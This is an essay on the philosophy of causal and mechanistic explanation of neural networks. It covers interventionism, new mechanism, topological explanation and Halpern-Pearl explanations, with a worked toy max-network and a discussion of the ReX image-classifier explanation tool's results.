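It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected. He still objects to accepting a few missed causes for the sake of a quick search, because networks may store some kinds of information with more backups than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

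The problem is also less serious for Woodward's definition than for one-at-a-time testing, because Woodward lets us hold the other variables at values other than their actual ones. With x2 at 3 instead of 7, lowering x1 changes the output, so x1 counts as a cause. Definitions of actual causation, which concern what caused one particular outcome, develop this idea further. Whether the output is overdetermined also depends on the contrast. If the question is why the output for (7, 7) was 7 rather than 9, there is no overdetermination, since raising either input to 9 would have made the output 9.

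### When dependence doesn't carry through

The second mistake is to assume that if B depends on A, and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Mueller uses an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Lewis's rule about chains implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, which most people find odd.

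Neural networks can easily behave like this, because a change usually travels along many paths at once. On the input (7, 3), Y1 depends on x2, and the output depends on Y1. Lowering Y1 alone from 4 to 3 lowers the output from 7 to 6.5. But a small change to x2 leaves the output at 7, because its effects through Y1 and Y3 cancel.

Mueller's example comes from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had looked for the features it uses to predict "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Features are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. One feature in the model's attention layers promoted the next item in a sequence, but their diagram showed nothing causing it. Their method had kept only features that affected the final prediction.

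Mueller repeated the method, but measured effects on the succession feature instead of the prediction. He found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers in any order, and then features for increasing sequences. Another series of features started with commas. The new diagram shows how the model builds up the idea of a next number. It also includes a feature for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts he used.

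He advises reading each arrow in such a diagram as a claim about the two parts it joins, and assuming nothing about parts further apart unless everything between them passes through a single bottleneck. Researchers who want to predict how a model will behave on new inputs should keep some parts that have only local effects, while those who want to edit the model may need only the parts that change its output. The choice of which causes to include therefore depends partly on the diagram's purpose, although each arrow is still either right or wrong.

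Mueller doesn't recommend giving up counterfactuals. He considers several rival theories, including one that treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, and asks what that quantity could be in a modern language model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a later survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), still measures a component's influence by changing it and seeing what happens. It describes one method that works backwards from the output, finding the components that affect it and then the components that affect those, much as Mueller did with Pythia.

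### How much context interventionists allow

Interventionists already accept much of the approximate and context-relative view. Woodward requires only approximate truth, and the generalizations in his account can hold over a limited range. What counts as a direct cause also depends on which variables are considered.

The size of an effect also depends on the value we substitute. On the input (7, 3), setting Y1 to 0 lowers the output by 2. Setting it to 5/3, its average when both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, lowers the output by about 1.2. Setting it to 6, its value for the input (9, 3), raises the output by 1. Mueller and colleagues warn that this choice significantly affects which components look influential.

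But Woodward's definition doesn't mention communities or purposes, so interventionists have to disagree with Vallverdú if he means that the causal facts themselves depend on a perspective.

How many variables make a difference to a network's output can depend on how people choose to describe its inputs. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two positive inputs, x1 and x2. One engineer uses x1 and x2 as the variables, and another uses their difference, D = x1 − x2, and their sum, S = x1 + x2. For (7, 3), the first engineer says that only x1 matters, since small changes to x2 have no effect. The second says that both D and S matter, because the output is ½(|D| + S). But they make the same prediction if someone changes the input to (7, 4). The first predicts 7 because x1 is still 7, and the second predicts ½(3 + 11), which is also 7.

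## What do mechanistic accounts add, and do neural networks have mechanisms?

One advantage of describing the small network's inputs by their sum and difference, rather than by x1 and x2, is that the hidden units compute the sum and the size of the difference. Mechanists care about this because they think explaining a system's behaviour requires showing how its parts produce it, not just which changes would alter the output.

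### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out the view now called new mechanism. They described a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. Rabiza (2024) applies this view to deep networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. To explain a phenomenon mechanistically, a researcher first describes it, then identifies the parts, what each does, and how they are organised.

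In the small network, the parts are the hidden units and the output unit, and their activities are simple arithmetic. The organisation matters as much as the parts. If Z subtracted Y1 and Y2 from Y3 instead of adding them, the same hidden units would produce the smaller of the two inputs.

Mechanisms also have levels, because a part can itself be a mechanism. Y1 multiplies, adds and rectifies, and circuits on a chip carry out each of these steps. Mechanists stop at parts that researchers in their field consider unproblematic, rather than continuing down to fundamental physics. Rabiza adds that practical considerations and people's interests determine where they stop.

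Mechanists also need a rule for deciding which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. In 2007, Craver proposed mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour and changing the behaviour can change the part. For example, a neuroscientist might damage a region of a rat's brain to see whether the rat can still find its way through a maze, and put a healthy rat in the maze to see whether the same region becomes active.

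Y1 passes both halves of the test. Forcing it to 0 on the input (7, 3) lowers the output to 5, and changing the input to (7, 5) lowers Y1 from 4 to 2. A fourth hidden unit whose connection to the output had a weight of zero would fail one half. Its value would change with the inputs, but overwriting it would never change the output, so it would be part of the network but not of the mechanism. The computer's power supply fails the other half. Cutting the power stops the output, but the power supply stays the same whichever numbers the network is comparing.

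Whether a variable is part of a mechanism can depend on the range of inputs. In the factory where the first reading is always at least as high as the second, Y2 is always 0. Changing the readings within that range doesn't change Y2, so it isn't part of the mechanism there, but it would be if the second reading could be higher than the first. Craver's definition allows for this by restricting the test to conditions relevant to the requested explanation.

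Philosophers have objected that the second half of the test isn't an intervention in Woodward's sense, because a whole behaviour isn't a separate cause of what its own parts do. This is a serious problem for a theory of what parts are, but it causes little trouble in practice with a network, because researchers just change the input and read off the activations.

### Why safety might require knowing the mechanism

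The three-unit network and the simpler two-unit one, which adds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2), give the same output for all positive inputs. Suppose the second sensor breaks and reads −3 while the first reads 7. The three-unit network still outputs 7, but the two-unit network outputs 10. Its first unit subtracts x2 and its second normally adds x2 back, but the second unit outputs 0 when x2 is negative. An engineer who knew the mechanism could have predicted this fault. An interventionist could also have found it, but only by thinking to try negative readings or examining the hidden units.

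In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make a similar argument about large systems. They say most work on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which developers build many separate methods, such as LIME, and match each one to a particular situation. These methods can show which features influenced a decision, or what an applicant should change to get a different one. But Kästner and Crook think the results usually remain unconnected, and don't show how the system works as a whole or what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

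Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. A label stuck on an object could fool it, so that it classified an apple with the word "phone" on it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A method that highlighted the label would have shown that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases. Kästner and Crook ask us to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

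The example shows that knowledge of a mechanism can reveal a danger that testing missed, though not that such knowledge is always necessary for safety. Kästner and Crook present it as a complement to testing rather than a replacement. They also admit that mechanistic research takes a lot of time, money and skill, and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They answer the worry that researchers can't keep up with new models by arguing that findings about one model may carry over to others. They even see some benefit in the delay, since requiring a mechanistic explanation before deployment would allow more time for slow political processes.

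### How researchers took apart a curve detector

Both Rabiza and Kästner and Crook use the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and his colleagues studied. Some of its neurons respond to curves. The researchers wanted to know how, and their work went through three stages that mechanists recognise from biology:

1. **Decomposition** breaks a behaviour down into simpler functions. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They labelled the neurons and grouped them into families, such as detectors of lines, curves and colour contrasts.
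2. **Localisation** assigns each function to a part of the system. The researchers followed the connections back from the curve detectors, layer by layer, to the input. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed into neurons that detect lines and rough curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters.
3. **Recomposition** puts the parts back together. One of the researchers took a blank network and set its weights by hand to carry out the same steps. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the originals did.

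The researchers also considered whether these neurons detected a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They tested the neurons with artificial images, and the neurons still responded to curves when the colour and fill changed.

Kästner and Crook call the recomposition a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably fail, but recomposition alone wouldn't be one. Someone who built the two-unit network by hand would find that it matched the three-unit network perfectly on positive inputs, and might wrongly conclude that both worked the same way. The InceptionV1 researchers had better evidence because they had read the original weights first and copied the structure they found. Their handmade network shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from tracing the weights.

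How far this approach can go is less clear. A circuit with 50,000 parameters is tiny compared with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't have to examine parameters one at a time, because patterns recur. For instance, many neurons in InceptionV1 detect the same shape at different angles, so one description covers all of them. Critics also say that functions in a network are too spread out to assign to separate parts. Kästner and Crook accept that functions may not line up with neurons or layers, but they think researchers may find other kinds of parts that do match. They also think that networks can be decomposed to varying degrees, and that researchers can only find out how far by trying.

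Rabiza describes one attempt to find better parts. Researchers at Anthropic analysed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and found more than 4,000 features, each a combination of neuron activations, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers could also choose how many features to look for, and looking for more revealed finer distinctions. So the parts a mechanist finds depend partly on the level of detail they choose.

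### Real parts and no gaps

Many AI researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- They are *model-level*, so they explain the network itself rather than a larger product that adds tools or special prompts to it.
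- They are *ontic*, so they cite things that really exist in the network, not just ideas that help people make sense of it.
- They are *causal-mechanistic*, so they go step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- They are *falsifiable*, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

Grimsley's *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that clearly fails the ontic condition. Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained one AI to play the video game Frogger and another to explain its moves. They recorded people playing the game, asked them to explain what they had just done, and trained the second AI to produce similar explanations. Its explanations sounded natural, but they were what a person might have said in that situation, not accounts of what had happened inside the first AI.

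The two conditions in the middle of the list also exclude explanations that an approximate, audience-relative view would accept. One example is "the output is the average of the inputs". When the inputs are 7 and 6.5, this gives 6.75 instead of 7, which may be close enough for the factory. But the average is half of Y3, so the explanation leaves out Y1 and Y2, and Y1 contributed to the output. "The output was 7 because 7 is the larger number" has no error, but it also fails because it skips every step between the inputs and the output.

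Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining a field of research, and they say that other kinds of interpretability can be valuable, so they would not call either explanation useless. But they want more than matching outputs. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. For positive inputs, the two-unit network is a behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful account of the three-unit one.

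Even so, they allow for a good deal of approximation and dependence on context. An explanation is explanatorily faithful only "to the extent that" its steps closely match the activations, and only for a given range of data. They also say that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and goals. Guaranteeing something about a critical system requires more precision than making a crude adjustment. They quote another researcher's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

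These concessions fit the no-gaps condition better than they first appear to, because an explanation can leave out detail without leaving out a step. Suppose we say that the network computes the absolute difference between the inputs, computes their sum, adds the two and halves the result. This explanation merges Y1 and Y2 into a single variable and ignores which input is larger, but its chain from input to output is complete. By contrast, "The output is the average" omits a step. An audience can reasonably ask for a coarser chain, and a mechanist can provide one. If the audience wants a chain with a step missing, the mechanist should at least say that it is missing and state the resulting error.

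Most existing explanations of large networks have gaps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) discusses induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. These heads help explain why a model continues "ABABA" with "B", but a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how looking at the earlier "B" leads it to predict another. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that defining "mechanistic" to require a complete causal path would exclude most early work in the field. They also find that people use the word much more loosely, sometimes for any study of a model's internals and sometimes just for work by a particular community of researchers.

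### Sketches and relevant detail

Mechanists allowed for incomplete explanations long before they took an interest in neural networks. Machamer, Darden and Craver distinguished a full account of a mechanism from a *sketch*, which has gaps that scientists don't yet know how to fill. Rabiza uses "sketch" for descriptions that deliberately leave out physical details. For example, an explanation of why a network refused a loan doesn't have to mention transistors. The hardware becomes relevant if it affects the result, as when a phone is too slow for the language model running on it.

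Critics have accused mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver and David Kaplan denied this in 2020. On their account, a complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another contains all the factors relevant to that contrast and nothing else. Suppose we ask why the network gave 7 for (7, 3) rather than the 3 it gives for (3, 3). Y1 and Y3 differ between the two cases, but Y2 is 0 in both, so a complete explanation of this contrast can leave out Y2, and adding it would not improve the explanation.

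This brings mechanists close to the view that context selects among causal facts, since the person asking chooses the contrast. But mechanists are reluctant to accept that a false statement can be an explanation. They can use "the output is the average" as a convenient summary with a known error, though they would say that the real explanation is the mechanism the summary describes inaccurately.

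### Is a network too complex for causal explanation?

New mechanism is one of the four accounts of explanation that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think apply to neural networks. One of their examples is a network that examines mammograms. In a passage quoted in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, they describe feeding in the image and performing each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. They say these processes and interactions together lead to the output.

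Grimsley disagrees. His main case is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Researchers had hoped that the attention weights would show which words mattered to an output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace studied a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They could change the attention weights so that a word like "was" appeared important instead of one like "waste", and the network still gave the review the same score. Serrano and Smith deleted many of the highest attention weights, and the output often didn't change. Both teams doubted that attention explained the output.

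Grimsley accepts their conclusion but thinks this way of investigating a deep network can't succeed. He argues that a deep network has so many interconnected nodes that nobody can separate the value of one from the values of all the others, so no intervention can be "surgical" in the way Woodward requires. Without surgical interventions, he says, we can't find out what depends on what, so causal explanation fails.

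This objection is mistaken, because an intervention can be surgical even if overwriting one activation changes thousands of later ones. Woodward allows changes that result from the overwritten activation. He rules out interventions that affect the output by some other route, and a researcher who can edit a single stored number can avoid those. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and as precisely as they like. Grimsley himself accepts that the attention experiments were possible, and attention weights are numbers in a computer like any others.

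He also argues that causal explanation must fail for any uninterpretable network because, by definition, nobody can establish the relationships between its parts. But then we need evidence that a particular network is uninterpretable in this sense, and its size alone isn't enough. Nobody can take in every causal relationship in a large network at once, but that is a problem for causal explanation only if an explanation has to include them all.

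Grimsley hopes that non-causal explanations will do better, but he sees problems with those too. Mathematics might explain how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas, but the explanation would also have to include something about actual strawberries and bananas. Philosophers have argued that models can explain things, but usually the model is distinct from what it explains, and here we want to explain the model itself. He concludes that philosophers need new accounts of explanation.

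### Is a network too abstract?

*Machine Learning models as Mathematics* objects to the account of the mammogram network for a different reason. The same software can run on many machines, and it stays the same when one of them breaks. Suppose a faulty memory chip in the factory makes the computer give 5 for (7, 3). An engineer would need a causal explanation of the fault, but wouldn't say that the network now computes a different function. The network's correct output is still 7, which is why we can call 5 a malfunction. So when we ask why a network gives a certain output, we are usually asking about the abstract program, and the paper therefore treats the answer as noncausal.

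The objection is right that causal claims about a network usually assume that the hardware works, but this does not affect most of the mechanistic account. The paper itself allows a non-causal "mechanism sketch" of a network, in which mathematical operations replace activities. According to the paper, such a sketch would differ little from an interventionist explanation, since both would describe what makes a difference to the output.

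Whether that is true depends on what we think a network is. If it is only a function from inputs to outputs, then the two-unit and three-unit networks are the same for positive inputs, and there is nothing more to explain. If it is a series of operations, they are different, and explaining how each one works means describing its parts and their organisation, which amounts to describing a mechanism.

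Rabiza considers a similar objection from strict mechanists, who want the physical details at every level. Most networks run as matrix operations on ordinary chips, so no physical object corresponds to a given neuron. He replies that an abstract description still places limits on the hardware, which must be able to distinguish enough states to carry out the computation. He also borrows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's example of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its parts have functions, and its organisation explains what it computes, even if nobody ever builds one. Rabiza concedes that such explanations are incomplete, but the missing details rarely matter when people ask about a network's decisions.

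### Explaining by shape instead of parts

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) is less confident that mechanists can explain large models. Each part of a large network may depend on so many others that studying the parts separately tells us little about the whole, and success with small circuits doesn't guarantee success with large ones. He proposes topological explanations, which appeal to a network's overall pattern of connections or to the overall shape of its data.

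He takes a simple example from Olah. Suppose a network has to sort numbers into class A, which runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B, which runs from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If every hidden layer has only one unit, and the units use a smooth function that always rises, the network can stretch or squash the number line but can't rearrange it. A stays between the two halves of B, so no single cut-off will separate it from both, however many layers the network has. With two units in a hidden layer, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only the first is on.

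Following the philosopher Daniel Kostić, Rabiza requires a topological explanation to state what would have happened if the topology had been different. The example meets this requirement, since the network could have sorted the numbers with two hidden units. The explanation also needs no experiment, because the failure is mathematically certain.

Most of Rabiza's examples from actual research have weaker support. Corneanu and colleagues (2020) used topological measurements to predict networks' accuracy on new images, with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%. This is useful, but it is a correlation, and nobody had changed the topology to see whether the accuracy also changed. He calls many such cases candidate explanations.

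One of the better cases comes from Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019), who found that the first-layer filters of many image classifiers form a loop, because they detect edges at every angle. They fixed the first layer of some networks to an ideal version of this loop, then trained the networks on one set of digit images. On a different set of digits, these networks were substantially more accurate than networks whose first-layer filters were random or learned freely. This is experimental evidence, but a mechanist could reply that the researchers installed a set of edge detectors, which are parts, and that "loop" is just a convenient way of saying that there was one for every angle.

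Rabiza thinks topological and mechanistic explanations can complement each other by answering different why-questions, though he doesn't try to settle the long dispute over whether topological explanations are really mechanistic. The small network supports his view. One such question is why it needs more than one hidden unit. A single unit would reduce the two inputs to one weighted sum, so the network would have to give the same output for any inputs with the same sum. If the weights were equal, for instance, it couldn't distinguish (7, 3) from (6, 4), even though the larger number is 7 in one pair and 6 in the other. Other weights would cause similar confusions. This explains why no network with one hidden unit could do the task, without mentioning Y1, Y2 or Y3. But it doesn't explain how the three-unit network does it, or why the output for (7, 3) was 7 rather than 3.

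## How is one decision explained relative to what is already known?

People who ask why a network gave an output usually know part of the answer already. The factory operator may know both sensor readings but not what the network does with them, and an engineer may know the network but not the readings. Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a formal theory in which the right explanation depends on what the person knows. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this theory to explain why a network gave a photograph its label. The theory first defines causes, then explanations in terms of them.

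### The cause of one event

"David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about one event, unlike the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers call causation in a single event actual causation. Halpern and Pearl define it relative to a causal model and a context, which here means only the values of the variables determined outside the model. In the small network, the context sets the two inputs, and the rules determine everything else.

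Checking whether the effect would have happened without the cause doesn't work when there is a backup. Suppose that this time Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's would have, so it would have shattered even without her throw. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles such cases by holding some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No actual fact we could hold fixed gives the same result for Billy's throw.

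His definition has three conditions. Some variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an event E if:

1. X had the values x, and E happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that E would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

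(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E

where M is the model, u the context and w the actual values of W. The third condition removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also let W take values it didn't actually have. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved the new version right, and says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right. The new version still handles one of his examples awkwardly. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it took 120 kg to kill them, each company is a cause. If it took 50 kg, the two are a cause only together. If it took 80 kg, only A is a cause, although courts would typically want to hold B partly responsible too.

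### Two inputs of 7

Halpern also considers a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match both started, when either would have been enough. In his model, the value for the fire is the larger of the values for the lightning and the match, each 0 or 1, so the model works just like the small network. He concludes that the lightning and the match together are the cause, and that each is part of it.

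On the input (7, 7), the output likewise falls only if we lower both inputs. So if we ignore the hidden units and ask why the output was at least 7, the two inputs together are the cause, and each is part of it. We ask about "at least 7" rather than "exactly 7" because raising either input would have changed the output, so each input alone is a cause of the output being exactly 7.

The answer changes when we include the hidden units, whose values are 0, 0 and 14. Suppose we lower x1 to 3 but hold Y2 at its actual value of 0, so that it can't offset the decrease. Y3 falls to 10 and the output to 5, so x1 is a cause by itself. By the same argument, x2 is also a cause by itself.

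We get a third answer from the two-unit network, which adds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2). On the input (7, 7), its units have values 0 and 7, so the output is 7. If we lower x2 to 3 and hold the first unit at 0, the output falls to 3. But lowering x1 never brings the output below 7, whichever other variables we hold fixed.

| Model | Cause of the output being at least 7 on (7, 7) |
|---|---|
| No hidden units | x1 and x2 together |
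| Three hidden units | x1 by itself, and also x2 by itself |
| Two hidden units | x2 by itself |

Halpern found the same effect when he added variables for how the forest fire came about. He considers it a strength of the definition because, he says, including such variables suggests that we care about the mechanism. People could add variables to a forest fire model to get the answer they like, which is a real worry. It is less of a worry with a neural network, since anyone with access to the weights can check which hidden units the network has.

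### Explanations as news

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that someone doesn't know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of what they want explained. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. The explanation is his job for someone who already knows that asbestos causes cancer, but it is the link between asbestos and cancer for someone who already knows about his job.

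To make this exact, they represent a person's knowledge as a set K of contexts that the person considers possible. X = x explains E relative to K if:

1. E happens in every context in K, because the person already accepts that it happened.
2. X = x is a sufficient cause of E in every context in K where X = x. (A sufficient cause meets the 2005 conditions for a cause but may include irrelevant extras.)
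3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it would be news to the person.

Suppose an engineer knows how the small network works and sees an output of 7. The only other thing she knows is that each input was a whole number from 0 to 10. Of the 121 possible pairs, 15 give an output of 7. In eight of them x1 is 7 and x2 is anything from 0 to 7, and in the other seven x2 is 7 and x1 is lower. "x1 was 7" is an explanation because it is true in only eight of the 15 pairs, and in each of those a higher x1 would have changed the output. It would not have been an explanation for her if she had already known that x1 was 7.

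Unfortunately, "x2 was 3" also passes, even though an input of 3 is a strange explanation for an output of 7. It passes because it is true in only one of the 15 contexts, (7, 3), and raising x2 to 9 there would have changed the output.

Halpern's later definition, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) set out in an earlier version of their paper, deals with this. It requires that setting X to x would bring about E in every context in K. Setting x1 to 7 gives an output of 7 in all 15 contexts, but setting x2 to 3 doesn't, because in (2, 7), for example, it would give 3. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) also relaxes the fourth condition, so that a fact the person already knows can be an explanation, though only a trivial one.

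In Halpern and Pearl's original theory, someone who knows the rules and both inputs considers only one context possible, so no explanation can tell them anything new. Halpern and Pearl accept this because such a person already knows why the event happened. The result is strange for neural networks, because a developer can have a network's weights and a photograph, which together determine everything the network computes, and still wonder why it said "wolf". The theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, but with a large network most of the difficulty is in working out what follows.

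Halpern and Pearl allow people to be unsure which causal model is correct, and an explanation can then include information about the model. We could describe the developer as unsure which of several simple models fits her network. I think this is the best way to apply the theory to her, but K then has to represent what she understands rather than what is in her files.

### Two ways to score a partial explanation

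Halpern and Pearl also allow explanations that work in only some contexts. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and we hear that she took a holiday in the Canary Islands. This explains the tan unless it was cloudy there and she got the tan at a salon. If the chance that it was sunny is 0.9, given her tan and her trip, then the holiday is a partial explanation with a *goodness* of 0.9. The formula is

goodness = Pr(K′ | X = x)

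where K′ is what remains of K after we remove the contexts in which X = x is true but isn't a sufficient cause of E.

They define *explanatory power* in the same way, except that it uses the probabilities from before the person learned that E had happened:

explanatory power = Pr⁻(K′ | X = x)

Suppose x1 is 7, and x2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. The output is then 7 in eight of the 11 cases, so the explanatory power of "x1 was 7" is about 0.73. Its goodness is 1, because goodness counts only the cases in which the output was 7, and "x1 was 7" works in all eight of those. Either score applies only if the engineer thought beforehand that x1 might not be 7, since otherwise she would learn nothing from the explanation. If she also knows beforehand that x2 is at most 7, the explanatory power rises to 1 as well.

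Under the original definition, "x2 was 3" also has a goodness of 1, but its explanatory power is 1/11, or about 0.09. That is lower than the chance of an output of 7 before she knew anything about either input, which was 15/121, or about 0.12. So the problem with this answer shows up in its explanatory power but not in its goodness. Readers may need to check which formula a paper uses, because *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) uses both names for the first.

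Both scores require a causal link, not just a correlation. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it has no explanatory power for Halpern and Pearl, because forcing the barometer up wouldn't stop the rain. They don't say how to weigh these scores against the probability that the explanation is true. For example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" explains more than "Victoria went to the Canary Islands", but it is also less likely to be true.

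### From forest fires to photographs

Chockler and Halpern adapted the theory to image classifiers in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024). They treat the network as a single step from pixels to label, and assume that pixels don't cause one another. For example, covering a cat's ear in a photograph doesn't change the pixels that show the eye below it, even though ears and eyes usually appear together.

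In the 2025 version of their paper, Chockler and colleagues used every way of partly covering the photograph as the set of contexts. The 2026 version starts from one context, in which every pixel has a masking value. An explanation is a set of pixels that gives back the original label when we restore them and leave the rest masked, and no smaller part of the set would do the same. If the fully masked image gets a different label, a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when masking them is an actual cause of the original label's absence.

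This definition ignores what the person asking already knows, so a bird expert and a child who ask why the network labelled a photograph "heron" get the same pixels as an explanation. That is a sensible simplification for a tool that has no information about its users, but it keeps only the causal half of Halpern and Pearl's theory.

Finding an exact explanation is intractable in general, because the number of possible sets of pixels is enormous. The tool that Chockler and colleagues built, ReX, finds an approximate one:

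1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network with different combinations of them masked.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles it has to mask before masking this one changes the label.
3. It divides the promising rectangles again and repeats the process, until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
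4. It does all this from 20 random starting divisions by default, averages the scores and ranks the pixels.
5. It starts again from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original label comes back.

The restored pixels are the explanation, which is approximate in the sense that some of them may be unnecessary. They are certain to be enough to produce the label, because ReX has tested them on the network itself, whereas a LIME explanation comes from a separate linear model.

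### How small the explanations were

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three image classifiers: ResNet50, a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt-Large. They used three standard datasets (a small version of ImageNet, Pascal VOC2012 and ECSSD) and made a fourth, "Photobombing", by adding black patches to ImageNet photographs without changing the labels the networks gave. They compared ReX with eight other tools, though one of these ran only on ResNet50. The other tools rank pixels but don't pick out a sufficient set, so the researchers applied ReX's last step to their rankings.

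The table gives the average size of an explanation on ImageNet, as a share of the image, for ReX and four of the others.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX's explanations had the smallest average size in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The paper's introduction gives their size as 3–5% of the image, but this leaves out the ViT, where the averages ranged from 14% to 22%. ReX took about 6 seconds per image. Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internal layers, took about 4.

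The results were less one-sided on other measures. One common test restores pixels in order of rank and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. ReX did best in seven of the 12 combinations and LIME in the other five, including all four with the ViT. On the Photobombing images, about 96–97% of ReX's pixels were outside the black patches, and no other tool got above 92%.

The researchers also measured how much of each explanation fell inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. With ResNet50, ReX scored 64% on VOC2012, twice as much as the next best tool, but on ECSSD it scored 62% and Grad-CAM scored 67%. I don't think this measure is a good test of a causal explanation. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a correct explanation will fall outside the outline and get a low score. Chockler and colleagues say that an explanation should show what the network uses,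 even when this isn't intuitive to people.

Size is a better measure for their purposes, since they define an explanation as a set with no unnecessary parts. But measuring size favours the tool they designed to find small sets, and a small set isn't always the only one. In a photograph of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label, and so was the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one. A photograph of a starfish had four separate explanations. Someone who sees only one of these might wrongly think that the network would fail without it.

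A small set of pixels can also be enough to give the right label, but with very low confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a sufficient set for which the network's confidence was 0.04. A stricter kind of explanation, which takes confidence into account, needed 82% of an image with ResNet50.

### What replaces the missing pixels

The explanation also depends on the masking value. We can see this by applying the definition to the small network with the input (7, 3), treating "7" as the label.

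| Masking value | Output when both inputs are masked | Explanation of the 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x1 |
| 7 | 7 | Nothing |
| 9 | 9 | x1 and x2 |

With a masking value of 0, restoring x1 is enough to bring the output back to 7. With 9, we have to restore both inputs, because either one left at 9 would make the output 9. With 7, the masked input already gives the right output, so we restore nothing. The masking value therefore sets the contrast for the explanation. When we mask with 0, we are in effect explaining why the output was 7 rather than 0, and when we mask with 9, why it was 7 rather than 9.

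Chockler, Kroening and Sun wrote in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2021) that an explanation can't be empty. The 2026 definition allows empty explanations, which is more accurate. Suppose a classifier labels an all-black image "night sky". If we mask with black, every photograph it labels "night sky" will have an empty explanation, though masking with grey might identify the stars as the explanation.

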